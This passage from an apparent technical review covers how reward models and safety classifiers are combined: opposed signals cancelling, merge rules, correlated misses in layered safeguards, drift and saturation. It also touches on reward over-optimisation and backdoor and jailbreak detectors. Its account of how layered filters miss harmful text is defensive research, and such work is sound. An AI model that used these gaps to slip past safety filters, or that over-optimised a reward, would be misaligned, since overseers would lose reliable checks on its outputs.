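Moskovitz and colleagues then fitted a surface that predicts quality from both rewards. It peaked at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, which differed from the proxy points they had found for each reward separately. Training towards the joint values gave better results than training towards the separate ones. So a developer can't find the best stopping point for a combination by testing each reward alone.

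The experiment is weaker evidence about correlation, because it used one pair of rewards and did not vary the correlation between them. The joint point could also have moved because the best amount of one reward depends on the amount of the other, which can happen even if the two are uncorrelated. The surface came from runs that each trained on only one reward, and none of those runs reached the surface's highest point. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reuses the training method with a single reward model, so it does not retest the claim.

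### When the models oppose one another

The error formula assumes that every model's score rises with the target. If some scores fall as it rises, averaging also removes part of the signal. The table uses the earlier illustration, in which the target and each model's error have equal variance and errors correlate at 0.6. Every score changes by one point for each one-point change in the target, but some scores move in the opposite direction.

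| Models | Change in the average per point of target | Correlation with the target | Best-of-16 gain in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, rising with the target | 1.0 | 0.71 | 1.25 |
| Five rising | 1.0 | 0.77 | 1.36 |
| Four rising, one falling | 0.6 | 0.59 | 1.04 |
| Three rising, two falling | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

The errors shrink by the same amount in all three ensembles. When just one of five models has a reversed signal, the average is worse than a single model with the correct signal.

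Disagreement between opposed reward models is visible in their scores, unlike an error the models share. But the cautious rules tested by Coste and colleagues, which take the lowest score or penalise disagreement, don't recover the signal. In the cleaning-products example, the plain and vague warnings each scored 0.8 on one model and 0.2 on the other. Suppose a third response names only one of the two products that must never be mixed, and both models give it 0.5. All three responses have a mean of 0.5, but both rules select the third, which is useless to someone who needs to know both products.

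No published study appears to have measured this cancellation of the intended signal in a reward-model ensemble. Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues trained all the members of each ensemble for the same task on the same labels, so the members' intended signals were unlikely to conflict. Moskovitz and colleagues mention that safety and helpfulness rewards may conflict, but their experiment used neither. Zhang and colleagues tested a combined score that did worse than one of its components, but a weak component can cause that even if its signal doesn't oppose the others.

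### Keeping several possible rewards

In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) consider what to do when two learned rewards conflict and at least one must be wrong. They propose keeping a range of possible rewards, each with a probability, instead of averaging the two.

In one example, an assistant has to book a flight for Alice, who says she wants the shortest flight but has usually chosen cheap ones. The assistant has learned one reward from each source. The reward learned from her statement subtracts 9 points per hour and 1 per dollar, and the one learned from her past choices subtracts 1 point per hour and 9 per dollar.

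| Flight | Reward from what she said | Reward from past choices | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −35 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 |

The $2 flight scores best under the averaged reward, which gives the assistant no reason to check with Alice. If the assistant instead treats different trade-offs between the two rewards as possible, any of the four flights could be the best, so it has a reason to ask her.

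Krasheninnikov and colleagues list four properties that such a range of rewards should have, and show that none of the methods they consider fully satisfies all four. Their main method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), simulates how an agent would act under each reward, mixes the two sets of behaviour in random proportions, and infers a reward that would explain each mixture. A variant, MIRD-IF, also simulates rewards that take some feature weights from one source and some from the other.

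| Desired property | Weighted sum | MIRD | MIRD-IF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes every reward that takes each feature's weight from either source | No | No | Yes |
| Includes all the intermediate trade-offs | No | No | Yes |
| Keeps behaviour that both rewards produce | Only if they agree on all features | Yes | Only if all the mixed rewards agree too |
| Gives each source's behaviour a similar probability | No | Yes | Yes |

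The third property matters because adding two rewards can lose something that either would have produced alone. Suppose there are three options with features (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0.8, 0.8, 0). One reward counts only the first feature and the other only the second. Each reward is highest for an option that has the third feature, but their sum is highest for the option without it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues use a case of this kind to show that the sum lacks the property. Neither reward gave the third feature any weight, so this isn't quite cancellation.

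One test of these methods used a simulated kitchen, where an agent could turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then cake or avocado toast. Every step was irreversible, and the agent tried to avoid steps that would rule out a possible reward. One source gave 3 points for cake, the other gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. When the two rewards were summed, the agent made cake or toast. With MIRD, it made dough, which kept both options open. With MIRD-IF, it left the flour alone, because the high values for cake and toast might both be mistakes and pasta might be the right choice.

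The best result depends on how much the developer trusts the sources. If both are right that pasta is not the best choice, saving the flour is needlessly cautious. In another test, one source rewarded only toast and the other gave a smaller reward only for cake. Adding the rewards always led to toast. The two MIRD methods were the least likely to let the larger reward determine the outcome, although they sometimes made the agent do nothing. These tests used only two rewards in a small, fully known environment, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave realistic environments to future work.

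Keeping a range of rewards helps if the system can ask a question or postpone an irreversible step. If it must choose at once and maximises the expected reward, only the mean of the range matters. If two opposed rewards each have a probability of one half, the system then ranks responses exactly as it would using their equal average. Best-of-n sampling chooses at once, so to benefit from the range a developer would have to add a step, such as asking the user when the rewards conflict.

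## What happens when safety classifiers are merged into one decision?

A safety filter has to decide whether to block a text, so the developer can do more than add the classifiers' scores. The filter can block a text when any classifier flags it, when most do, or only when all do. The right choice depends on whether the classifiers were built for the same harm and whether they make the same mistakes.

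### One detector against four

Suppose a developer averages the scores of five detectors, each trained on a different kind of harm. If a text explains how to commit fraud, the fraud detector might give it 0.95 and the other four might each give it 0.02. The mean is 0.21, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 lets the text through.

Averaging the log-odds makes the result worse. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.9 for 0.95 and −3.9 for 0.02. The average for one score of 0.95 and four of 0.02 is −2.5, which corresponds to a score of 0.07. The four low scores are correct, since the text contains none of the harms those classifiers detect, but averaging lets them lower the combined score as if they were evidence that the text is harmless.

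A threshold of 0.2 would catch the fraud text, but it would also block a harmless chemistry lesson that scores 0.25 on all five detectors. The lesson has the higher mean, so no threshold on the mean can block the fraud text and allow the lesson. The fraud detector still raises the mean, so its signal is diluted rather than cancelled.

Taking the maximum solves this problem, since the highest score is 0.95. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) uses this rule to merge probes, small classifiers that each detect a different type of harm from a language model's internal activations. On 100 harmful prompts and 100 school mathematics problems, the merged probes worked well in the middle layers of a Llama model, but classified too many harmful prompts as safe in a Qwen model. Mathematics problems are an easy test of false alarms because they rarely mention anything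 dangerous.

When the filter uses the maximum score, a false alarm from any detector becomes a false alarm for the whole filter. If each of the five detectors wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, independently of the others, together they flag 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. To bring the total back to 1%, the developer would have to raise each detector's threshold until it wrongly flagged only about 0.2% of harmless texts, which would make it miss more harmful ones. The total is lower if the detectors raise false alarms on the same texts.

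### Which errors does each rule suit?

The table compares three rules for five detectors with independent errors. Each detector catches 80% of the harm it was built for and wrongly flags 1% of everything else.

| The filter blocks a text when | Caught, if all five detectors cover the harm | Caught, if only one covers it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any detector flags it | 99.97% | 80.8% | 4.9% |
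| At least three flag it | 94.2% | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| All five flag it | 32.8% | Almost none | Almost none |

Only the first rule works for specialised detectors. When all five detectors cover the same harm, a majority vote is a good compromise because it removes most isolated false alarms and misses.

A mean also suits detectors of the same harm, and it uses their confidence, which a vote discards. But one extreme score can have too much influence, especially when the scores are averaged as log-odds. If three detectors give 0.95 and a fourth gives 0.0001, the mean of the log-odds corresponds to a probability of 0.48, just below a threshold of 0.5.

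Requiring agreement suits detectors that rarely miss anything but raise different false alarms. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), five language models searched activity logs for signs of an attack and produced 37 distinct false alarms. Only one of these came from two models, and none came from three or more, so requiring two models to agree would have removed all but one. But a log contains many items that a model could wrongly flag, so two models are unlikely to pick the same one by chance. Chance agreement is more likely between classifiers that only answer "harmful" or "safe", because there is only one way to raise a false alarm on a given text.

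*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses a form of this rule to save money. A cheap classifier checks everything, and a more expensive one checks only what the first flags. The system blocks a text only if both flag it, so anything the first classifier misses gets through. The researchers therefore set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known harmful examples. In one version, it sent about 10% of traffic to the second classifier. The final version uses a probe for the first check and a probe combined with a separate classifier for the second. This version flagged 0.05% of exchanges on real traffic.

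### When two classifiers miss the same text

If two classifiers each miss 10% of harmful texts and their errors are independent, both miss 1%. If their errors are correlated, they miss more together. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, counting each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. If ρ is 0.5, both classifiers miss the same 5.5% of harmful texts (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09). The second classifier then catches only 45% of what the first one misses, instead of the 90% it would catch if the misses were uncorrelated.

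The same formula applies to false alarms. The table assumes that each classifier misses 10% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, if either can block | 1% | 5.5% |
| Misses, if both must agree | 19% | 14.5% |
| False alarms, if either can block | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| False alarms, if both must agree | 0.01% | 0.5% |

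Correlation therefore weakens the main benefit of each rule and reduces its cost.

One classifier can add nothing to another even when the correlation between their misses is low. If one misses 10% of harmful texts and the other misses 1%, that correlation can't exceed 0.30. At that value, the weaker classifier misses everything the stronger one misses, so adding it catches no more harmful texts.

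The formula also requires both classifiers to judge the same text. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards and found no pair whose failures were clearly more correlated than the results of repeating the test without any safeguards.

### Why diversity statistics are a loose guide

Researchers have many ways to measure how much classifiers' errors differ. Alotaibi and Ahmed list eight that Kuncheva and Whitaker compared in 2003. Four of them compare classifiers in pairs. For the two classifiers in the previous example, with a 10% miss rate and a correlation of 0.5, their values on harmful texts are:

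- correlation between errors: 0.5
- disagreement, the share of texts that exactly one classifier gets wrong: 9%
- double fault, the share that both get wrong: 5.5%
- Q = (ad − bc)/(ad + bc), where a is the share both get right, d is the share both get wrong, and b and c are the shares only one gets right: 0.92

The same pair of classifiers looks moderately correlated on one measure and nearly identical on another. The other four statistics (entropy, Kohavi–Wolpert variance, interrater kappa and a measure of difficulty) depend on how many classifiers classify each text correctly.

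Kuncheva and Whitaker found that the diversity of a group of classifiers is only loosely related to their combined accuracy. An invented example shows one reason. Two groups of three classifiers each judge ten texts, and every classifier is right about six of them.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Texts all three get right | 2 | 4 |
| Texts two get right | 6 | 0 |
| Texts one gets right | 0 | 6 |
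| Texts none get right | 2 | 0 |
| **Texts the majority gets right** | **8** | **4** |

If the split decisions are spread evenly among the classifiers, all eight statistics are the same for both groups, but the majority is right twice as often in group 1 as in the other group. Disagreement helps a vote only when the majority is right.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a related problem with language models acting as judges. When errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation could fall while the majority's decisions became less reliable.

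### How much do real judges share their errors?

Hossain and colleagues asked judges to choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. They converted the average correlation between errors, ρ̄, into an effective number of judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ̄)

This is the number of independent judges whose average error rate would be equally uncertain. It follows from the same algebra as averaging reward-model errors, and it doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right.

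The main experiment used five small, openly available models, each with two styles of prompt. These ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. The researchers also tested three leading models from different companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs, each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Judges from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did.

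On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, the three leading models had an error correlation of 0.60. Their majority vote was right on 68% of pairs, while the individual models averaged 71%. Adding other leading models and the small ones raised the majority vote's accuracy to 71.3%, even though the small models were less accurate individually.

Studies of other tasks found similar results. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average error correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested majority votes among three models on 200 radiology questions. Without reference material,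 all three models chose the same wrong answer on 5.9% of questions. The votes were more accurate than the average of the study's 34 models, but on average slightly less accurate than the best model in each group. That is a demanding comparison, because a developer may not know in advance which model is best.

Wrong labels can exaggerate these correlations. When a label is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that reviewers checked 3,107 apparent errors by a safety classifier and attributed 19.4% of them at least partly to wrong benchmark labels.

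Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by reversing up to 10% of them at random, and the error correlation among their ten small judges rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of pairs, and wrong labels raise the correlation much more when judges are accurate. For example, if 4% of labels are wrong and two judges each independently misjudge 4% of pairs, both appear to be about 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.46. Wrong labels could therefore account for much of the correlation among the leading models on RewardBench. Hossain and colleagues say that their experiment doesn't identify the cause.

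Models rarely make some kinds of errors on the same items. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested whether rewording a safety policy changes a judge's verdicts. For every pair of models, fewer than 20% of the items whose verdict changed for either model changed for both. Voting should reduce these errors, even if it does little about mistakes the models share.

### Equal weights on ten safety rules

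In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of equal weights in safety scoring. They trained a reward model with ten outputs, called heads, each scoring a response on one safety rule. The rules cover privacy, discrimination, respectful communication, toxic language, sexual content, public health, intellectual property, hate speech, violence and cybersecurity. A larger language model supplied the training scores, from 0 to 1, for about 70,000 pairs of responses.

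They found that rules with more evenly spread scores were worse at identifying the response that people preferred. They measured spread by entropy:

H = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

where p(z) is the share of responses that receive score z. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same score and highest if all scores are equally common. Across the ten rules, its correlation with accuracy was between −0.84 and −0.96, depending on the dataset. ENCORE therefore gives each rule a weight proportional to e^(−H/2), so a rule whose entropy is 2 higher gets about 37% of the weight.

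The table shows accuracy on the safety tasks in RewardBench for reward models built from two different starting models.

| Weights | First starting model | Second starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.2% | 80.6% |
| Equal | 85.5% | 77.7% |
| Set by a trained network | 86.0% | – |
| ENCORE | 88.5% | 83.1% |

Most of the gain for the first model came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. The second column is less reliable. *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the paper, reports the same five task scores for a different method and starting model, but with an average of 87.3% instead of 83.1%.

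The results suggest that unreliable rules diluted the combined signal, rather than that signals cancelled each other. Differences in spread may also have contributed, because scores spread more evenly often have a larger variance, so equal nominal weights may have given the least accurate rules the largest effective weights. ENCORE would partly correct this, but Li and colleagues did not compare it with standardising the scores.

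They also offer a proof that training would give high-entropy rules almost no weight. The proof assumes that such a rule doesn't score better responses higher than worse ones, but a rule could spread its scores evenly and still score every better response above every worse one. The proof therefore applies only to uninformative rules, and the only evidence linking those rules to high entropy is the measured correlation.

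This matters for a rule that is rarely relevant but vital when it is. In the extended version, the violence rule had notably high entropy, so ENCORE gives it a low weight. Under this rule, a response should condemn violence, but it is unclear what score a cake recipe should get. The scores might vary because most responses have nothing to do with violence. Averaging over all responses would hide this, even if the rule works well on the responses that do involve violence.

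Low entropy can also mislead. If responses break one rule 1% of the time and another 50% of the time, and both heads classify every response correctly, the head for the rarely broken rule gets about 1.4 times the weight of the other. A head that misses most violations because it gives almost every response the same score also gets a high weight. Li and colleagues consider constant scores unlikely and suggest that such scores may reflect justified confidence.

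### Why an average cannot certify a critical quality

Better weights still leave a weighted average open to compensation. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves that a higher average never guarantees a higher score on a particular quality. The proof applies to any weighted average of two or more scores between 0 and 1, with positive weights that add up to 1:

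1. Choose the critical quality and call its weight w.
2. Let system A score 0 on that quality and 1 on all the others. Its average is 1 − w.
3. Let system B score b on every quality, where b is above 0 but below 1 − w. Its average is b.
4. A then has the higher average, although B is better on the critical quality.

With five equally weighted detectors, a system could miss every case of fraud and still average 0.80, ranking above a system that scored 0.79 on everything. The proof shows that this can happen, but not that it is common. Lonkar recommends setting a separate limit on the error rate for each critical quality, while still using the average to compare systems that meet all the limits.

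Checking that a classifier's error rate is below a set limit takes a lot of data. If the classifier makes no errors in n independent tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Catching 100 out of 100 harmful texts therefore shows only that the miss rate is probably below 3%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the developer would need to test about 2,995 harmful texts without a miss.

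### Do safety classifiers cancel in practice?

Safety classifiers often disagree. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three automated safety judges using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Llama Guard and WildGuard scored 0.66 with each other, and the other two pairs scored 0.47 and 0.48. This disagreement does not by itself show that their signals would cancel when combined, because cancellation requires scores that move in opposite directions and one judge may just be stricter than another.

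*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes disagreements that fit this pattern. The researchers used Llama Guard and a Qwen model to judge the same 5,040 responses. Llama Guard flagged some refusals as unsafe because they named the harmful topic, such as a refusal to help make a gun untraceable, while Qwen correctly classified them as refusals. Qwen labelled general explanations, such as how lock-picking works, as harmful compliance, while Llama Guard labelled them safe.

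If a filter counted each "harmful" verdict as 1 and each "safe" verdict as 0, the refusal and the explanation would both average 0.5. Qwen's score rises by 1 from the refusal to the explanation while Llama Guard's falls by 1, so the average can't distinguish the two responses. Blocking a response when either classifier labels it harmful would block both, and blocking only when both classifiers do would allow both. The researchers did not merge the verdicts, and their examples don't show how common this pattern is.

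There appears to be no documented case of a deployed safety filter whose components cancelled one another. Most published measurements concern errors that classifiers share. Cunningham and colleagues built a combination of probes and a separate classifier for deployment. They report that the probes seem to pick up signals the classifier misses, and that the two together can be more robust than either alone.

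## How does drift make a working combination start to cancel?

A composite with fixed weights can track its target when the developer tests it and stop tracking it later if the component scores drift. One component's spread may grow, nearly every response may come to earn one of the rewards, or the developer may replace a component. Even when every component stays the same, choosing responses with a high sum changes how the components relate to one another.

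### Changes in level and changes in ranking

Drift that adds the same amount to every text's score changes the composite's level, which matters only for flagging, and leaves its ranking alone.

*SpecGuard* (2026) describes a related problem with a detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a language model misbehave. The detector tracks how often the model accepts words proposed by a smaller model. The normal acceptance rate differs between chat, mathematics, code and summarisation, so a threshold set on one kind of work may raise too many false alarms on another. But the average rate with a trigger was far below normal on all four. Detection was hardest on summarisation, where the AUROC was 0.874, meaning that a triggered request looked more suspicious than a clean one about 87% of the time. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a similar risk for detectors of jailbreaks, which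 are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A threshold set on curated harmless prompts may flag a very different share of real users' messages.

A classifier's level can also become wrong when harmful texts become more or less common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives an example in which the share of positive cases rises to 35% while the classifier's predictions stay the same. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies grows from 0.01 to 0.15. Adding the same amount to the log-odds of every prediction corrects the level without changing the classifier's ranking.

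That correction can still change the ranking of a sum of probabilities. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a score of 0.5 to 0.73 and a score of 0.9 to 0.96, so the gap between the two texts shrinks from 0.40 to 0.23. If another component separates the same texts by 0.30 in the opposite direction, their order in the sum reverses. Testing the corrected classifier alone would not reveal this, because its own ranking is unchanged.

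### One component's spread grows

Suppose a developer adds three independent standardised components, so each accounts for a third of the composite's variance. If one component's standard deviation then triples, its variance rises from 1 to 9, and it accounts for 9/11 (82%) of the total. The other two account for 9% each.

If the scores are normally distributed, best-of-16 selection on the original sum raises every component by about 1.02 standard deviations. After the drift, it raises the drifted component by 1.60 of its new standard deviations and each of the others by only 0.53. The drifted component still passes its own tests because multiplying every score by three doesn't change their order.

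When drift widens the spread of one score, that score has more influence on the sum and dilutes the other signals. If it also opposes the target, it can cancel them. Suppose one score rises by 3 points for each point of target and another falls by 1. Their sum rises by 2, so the combination still works. If drift stretches the second score to three times its original spread, it falls by 3 instead, and the sum no longer responds to the target.

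Methods that standardise each reward within every group, such as GDPO, remove this kind of drift automatically. A developer who calculated the standard deviations once, before deployment, would have to recalculate them.

### Nearly every response earns a reward

A reward that is either 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of responses that earn it. This is 0.5 when half of them earn it, but only 0.14 when 98% do. At 98%, all eight responses in a group of eight would earn the reward about 85% of the time, so the other components would determine the ranking.

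Saturation can expose an existing cancellation. In the cleaning-products example, suppose a rule gives one point to any answer that contains a warning. While many answers have no warning, the rule helps the sum track the target. Once every answer has one, they all get the same point from the rule. The difference that still matters is whether the warning is plain or vague, and the helpfulness and safety scores cancel on that comparison.

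Often, every response in a group gets the same score on a reward. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), 57% of the training groups had eight right answers or eight wrong ones, so the correctness rewards gave almost no usable signal. In one run in *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), rewards did not vary within any group at any of the 21 steps, and the model learned nothing. Both cases used a single kind of reward. In a composite, the other rewards would have determined the update.

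In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) show two rewards saturating at different times. They trained a model to call tools with the same format and correctness rewards as Liu and colleagues, weighted equally. The correctness reward rose sharply and levelled off around steps 25 to 30. The format reward stayed near zero during that rise, then climbed and levelled off much later. The order depends on what the model has already learned. In *Segmentation before Answering* (2026), an earlier training stage had taught the model the format, so the format reward was high from the start while the accuracy reward rose from about 0.35 to over 0.55.

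He and colleagues argue that small leftover differences in a saturated reward are noise that can cancel the signal from a reward the model is still learning. These scores reproduce the figures in their example:

| Response | Saturated reward | Reward still being learned | Total | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0 |
| B | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| C | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 | −0.82 |
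| D | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 | −0.82 |

Response A is the only one to make progress on the second reward, but its advantage is zero. GDPO can make the problem worse because it gives both rewards the same spread. In a second example, A's lead on the new reward is large enough for GRPO to rank it first, but GDPO ranks it below B, giving A an advantage of 0.32 and B an advantage of 0.84.

The arithmetic in the examples is correct, but they don't closely match the tool-calling experiment. The format reward in that experiment is either 0 or 1, so a response can't score 0.04 on it. The correctness reward uses rules to compare each tool call with a reference, so a slightly lower score reflects a real mistake, not noise. The argument fits better when a language model assigns the scores, because its judgements are noisy.

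Their remedy, Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW), weights each reward by its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) in the current batch of responses. With SAW, the format reward levelled off earlier. Accuracy on a tool-calling benchmark rose by between 0.08 and 1.04 percentage points over equal weights, across two model sizes and both GRPO and GDPO. For summaries of Reddit posts, the total score out of 20 rose from 18.20 to 18.80 with GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. Neither reward saturated in the Reddit runs, so adjusting for saturation cannot explain those gains. Both experiments used only two rewards.

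The coefficient of variation is also a doubtful measure of saturation. A 0-or-1 reward has the same standard deviation, 0.22, whether 5% or 95% of responses earn it, but its coefficient is 4.4 at 5% and 0.23 at 95%. SAW therefore favours rewards that the model rarely earns. He and colleagues also have to shift the correctness reward so that it is never negative, which they acknowledge compresses its coefficient. A coefficient near zero doesn't prove that the reward has stopped separating good responses from bad ones.

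### Replacing a component

A developer can improve one component and make the composite worse. Suppose two standardised components correlate at 0.5 and 0.4 with the target and are uncorrelated with each other. Their sum correlates at 0.64 with the target. The developer retrains the second component, which now correlates at 0.5 with the target but also at 0.8 with the first. The sum's correlation with the target falls to 0.53, because the retrained component mostly measures what the first one already measures.

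Replacing a classifier can also make signals cancel. Suppose the old safety classifier scored the plain and vague warnings 0.8 each, so that adding the helpfulness scores put the plain one ahead, 1.6 to 1.0. A new version catches more recipes for toxic gas but lowers the plain warning's safety score to 0.2. Both warnings now total 1.0, even though the new classifier does better on its own test.

Sometimes another company changes a component. Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores text for toxicity. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites Pozzobon (2023), who found that the API's scores changed enough between evaluation periods to alter the ranking of language models. Jigsaw has since announced the end of the service (*Bye Bye Perspective API*, 2026). Anyone who used it in a composite has to find a replacement, which may correlate differently with the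 other components.

Some safety classifiers read a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside the model, so updating the model can affect a classifier that nobody has retrained. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such updates in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* by perturbing the embeddings of online comments. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.85–0.90 to about 0.50, no better than chance, but its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. In 72% of its mistakes, its confidence was above 0.8.

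A classifier like that adds noise to a composite at almost full strength. If two uncorrelated components each correlate at 0.6 with the target, their sum correlates at 0.85. If one turns into noise with the same spread, the correlation drops to 0.42, below the 0.6 of the working component alone.

The simulation is weak evidence about real updates, as Sahoo and colleagues partly acknowledge. They describe the damaging amount of noise as a rotation of about 1°, but their formula for random noise adds it to each of an embedding's 896 numbers, which gives a rotation of about 31°. They also report a collapse when every embedding moves by the same amount in the same direction. By their formula, this shift should add nearly the same amount to every score and leave the AUROC almost unchanged.

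### Safety classifiers across time, language and wording

*Hatevolution* (2025) tested detectors on hate speech from 2017 to 2022. Most language models became worse at detecting hateful text and better at recognising text that wasn't hateful. Perspective API's F1 score for hateful text, which combines the share of hateful texts caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.49 on texts from 2017, 0.35 on those from 2018 and 0.44 on those from 2022. Its F1 score for text that wasn't hateful rose from 0.72 in 2017 to 0.84 in 2022. F1 also depends on how common hate speech is in each year's sample, so if hate speech became rarer, both trends could appear even if the classifiers' error rates stayed the same.

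Language also affects how well safety classifiers perform. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), the developers of two safety classifiers report coverage of 17 and 119 languages, but multilingual training data relies heavily on machine translations from English. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that every family of safety classifiers it tested performed best in English. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that even rewording a text in the same language can change its score, with larger changes for smaller classifiers.

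If a classifier scores all text in one language too low by the same amount, it can cause errors at a fixed threshold, but it doesn't change best-of-n rankings as long as all the candidates are in that language. If the classifier can't tell harmful from harmless text in that language, the sum lacks the intended safety signal, and helpfulness may determine the ranking.

Developers may not notice these failures. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) points out that a classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80% produces no error signal until someone supplies correct labels. A shift in its scores is visible sooner but harder to interpret. Leong created shifts for four classifiers by following harmless prompts with mostly harmful ones, which would change even a perfect classifier's scores.

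### How selecting on the sum creates a negative correlation

The components can also become negatively correlated even if none of them changes. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent standardised scores that follow bell curves, and the system keeps the responses with the highest sums.

1. Let S = x₁ + x₂ and D = x₁ − x₂. Both have a variance of 2. They are uncorrelated and jointly normal, so they are independent.
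2. Selecting on S therefore leaves the variance of D at 2 but reduces the variance of S to 2v, where v is less than 1. For the top 10%, v is 0.169.
3. Since x₁ = (S + D)/2 and x₂ = (S − D)/2, their covariance is (Var(S) − Var(D))/4 and each has a variance of (Var(S) + Var(D))/4.
4. Their correlation is the ratio of the two, (v − 1)/(v + 1). For the top 10%, this is −0.71.

Statisticians call this collider bias. A response with a low x₁ can reach the top 10% only if its x₂ is high, so in that group low scores on one tend to accompany high scores on the other. The effect is strong enough to hide a positive correlation.

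| Responses kept | v | Correlation, if originally 0 | Correlation, if originally 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Top half | 0.36 | −0.47 | 0.04 |
| Best of 16 for each prompt | 0.30 | −0.54 | −0.06 |
| Top 10% | 0.17 | −0.71 | −0.33 |
| Top 1% | 0.10 | −0.82 | −0.55 |

A developer who checks the composite on ordinary responses may therefore misjudge how well it ranks the responses the system will output. Many ordinary responses are better or worse than others on both scores, and the sum ranks those well. In the top 10%, most of the remaining differences are trade-offs between the scores, where the weights matter most. If readers value x₁ three times as much as x₂, the equal sum correlates with their judgements at 0.89 across all responses, but at only 0.64 in the top 10%. The negative correlations that McClelland found among the options people seriously consider arise in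 a similar way.

This negative correlation doesn't justify subtracting a component. If x₁ measures the target perfectly and x₂ is unrelated to it, x₂ will still correlate at −0.71 with the target among the top 10% of combined scores, even though raising x₂ doesn't lower the target.

The derivation applies directly to best-of-n, but only by analogy to training, which can also teach the model to write responses that are better on both scores. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models agreed less as training went on. Selection could help explain this, but the reward models could also have made different errors on unfamiliar responses.

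### Do reward models get worse as the trained model changes?

A reward model learns from a fixed set of responses, but the model it scores keeps changing during training. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* that this makes a fixed reward model less accurate and contributes to overoptimisation. Their method, R2M, updates the reward model during training without new human labels. It gives the reward model the internal activations of the model it scores, as well as the text. After each training step, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and trains a small part of the reward model to separate them further.

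The researchers trained two language models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, then tested the reward models on 1,024 response pairs from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset.

| Reward model | Accuracy with the 3B model | Accuracy with the 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 72.3% | 72.3% |
| R2M, before its updates | 68.3% | 69.2% |
| R2M, after its updates | 77.4% | 78.6% |

With GRPO, R2M also raised the language models' win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation that adjusts for length, from 22.7% to 25.8% for the smaller model and from 29.5% to 35.6% for the larger one.

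These results show that updating helped, but they don't show that the fixed reward model had become less accurate, because the test pairs were the same throughout and its 72.3% couldn't change. The claim that its accuracy falls rests on an upper limit on its error, which rises as the responses move away from the original ones. The error can stay the same while the limit rises, and the limit for R2M contains the same drift term.

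Updating can also make results worse. When Huang and colleagues retrained only the reward model's final scoring layer, without the activations, the win rate for summaries under GRPO fell from 75.2% to 67.0%.

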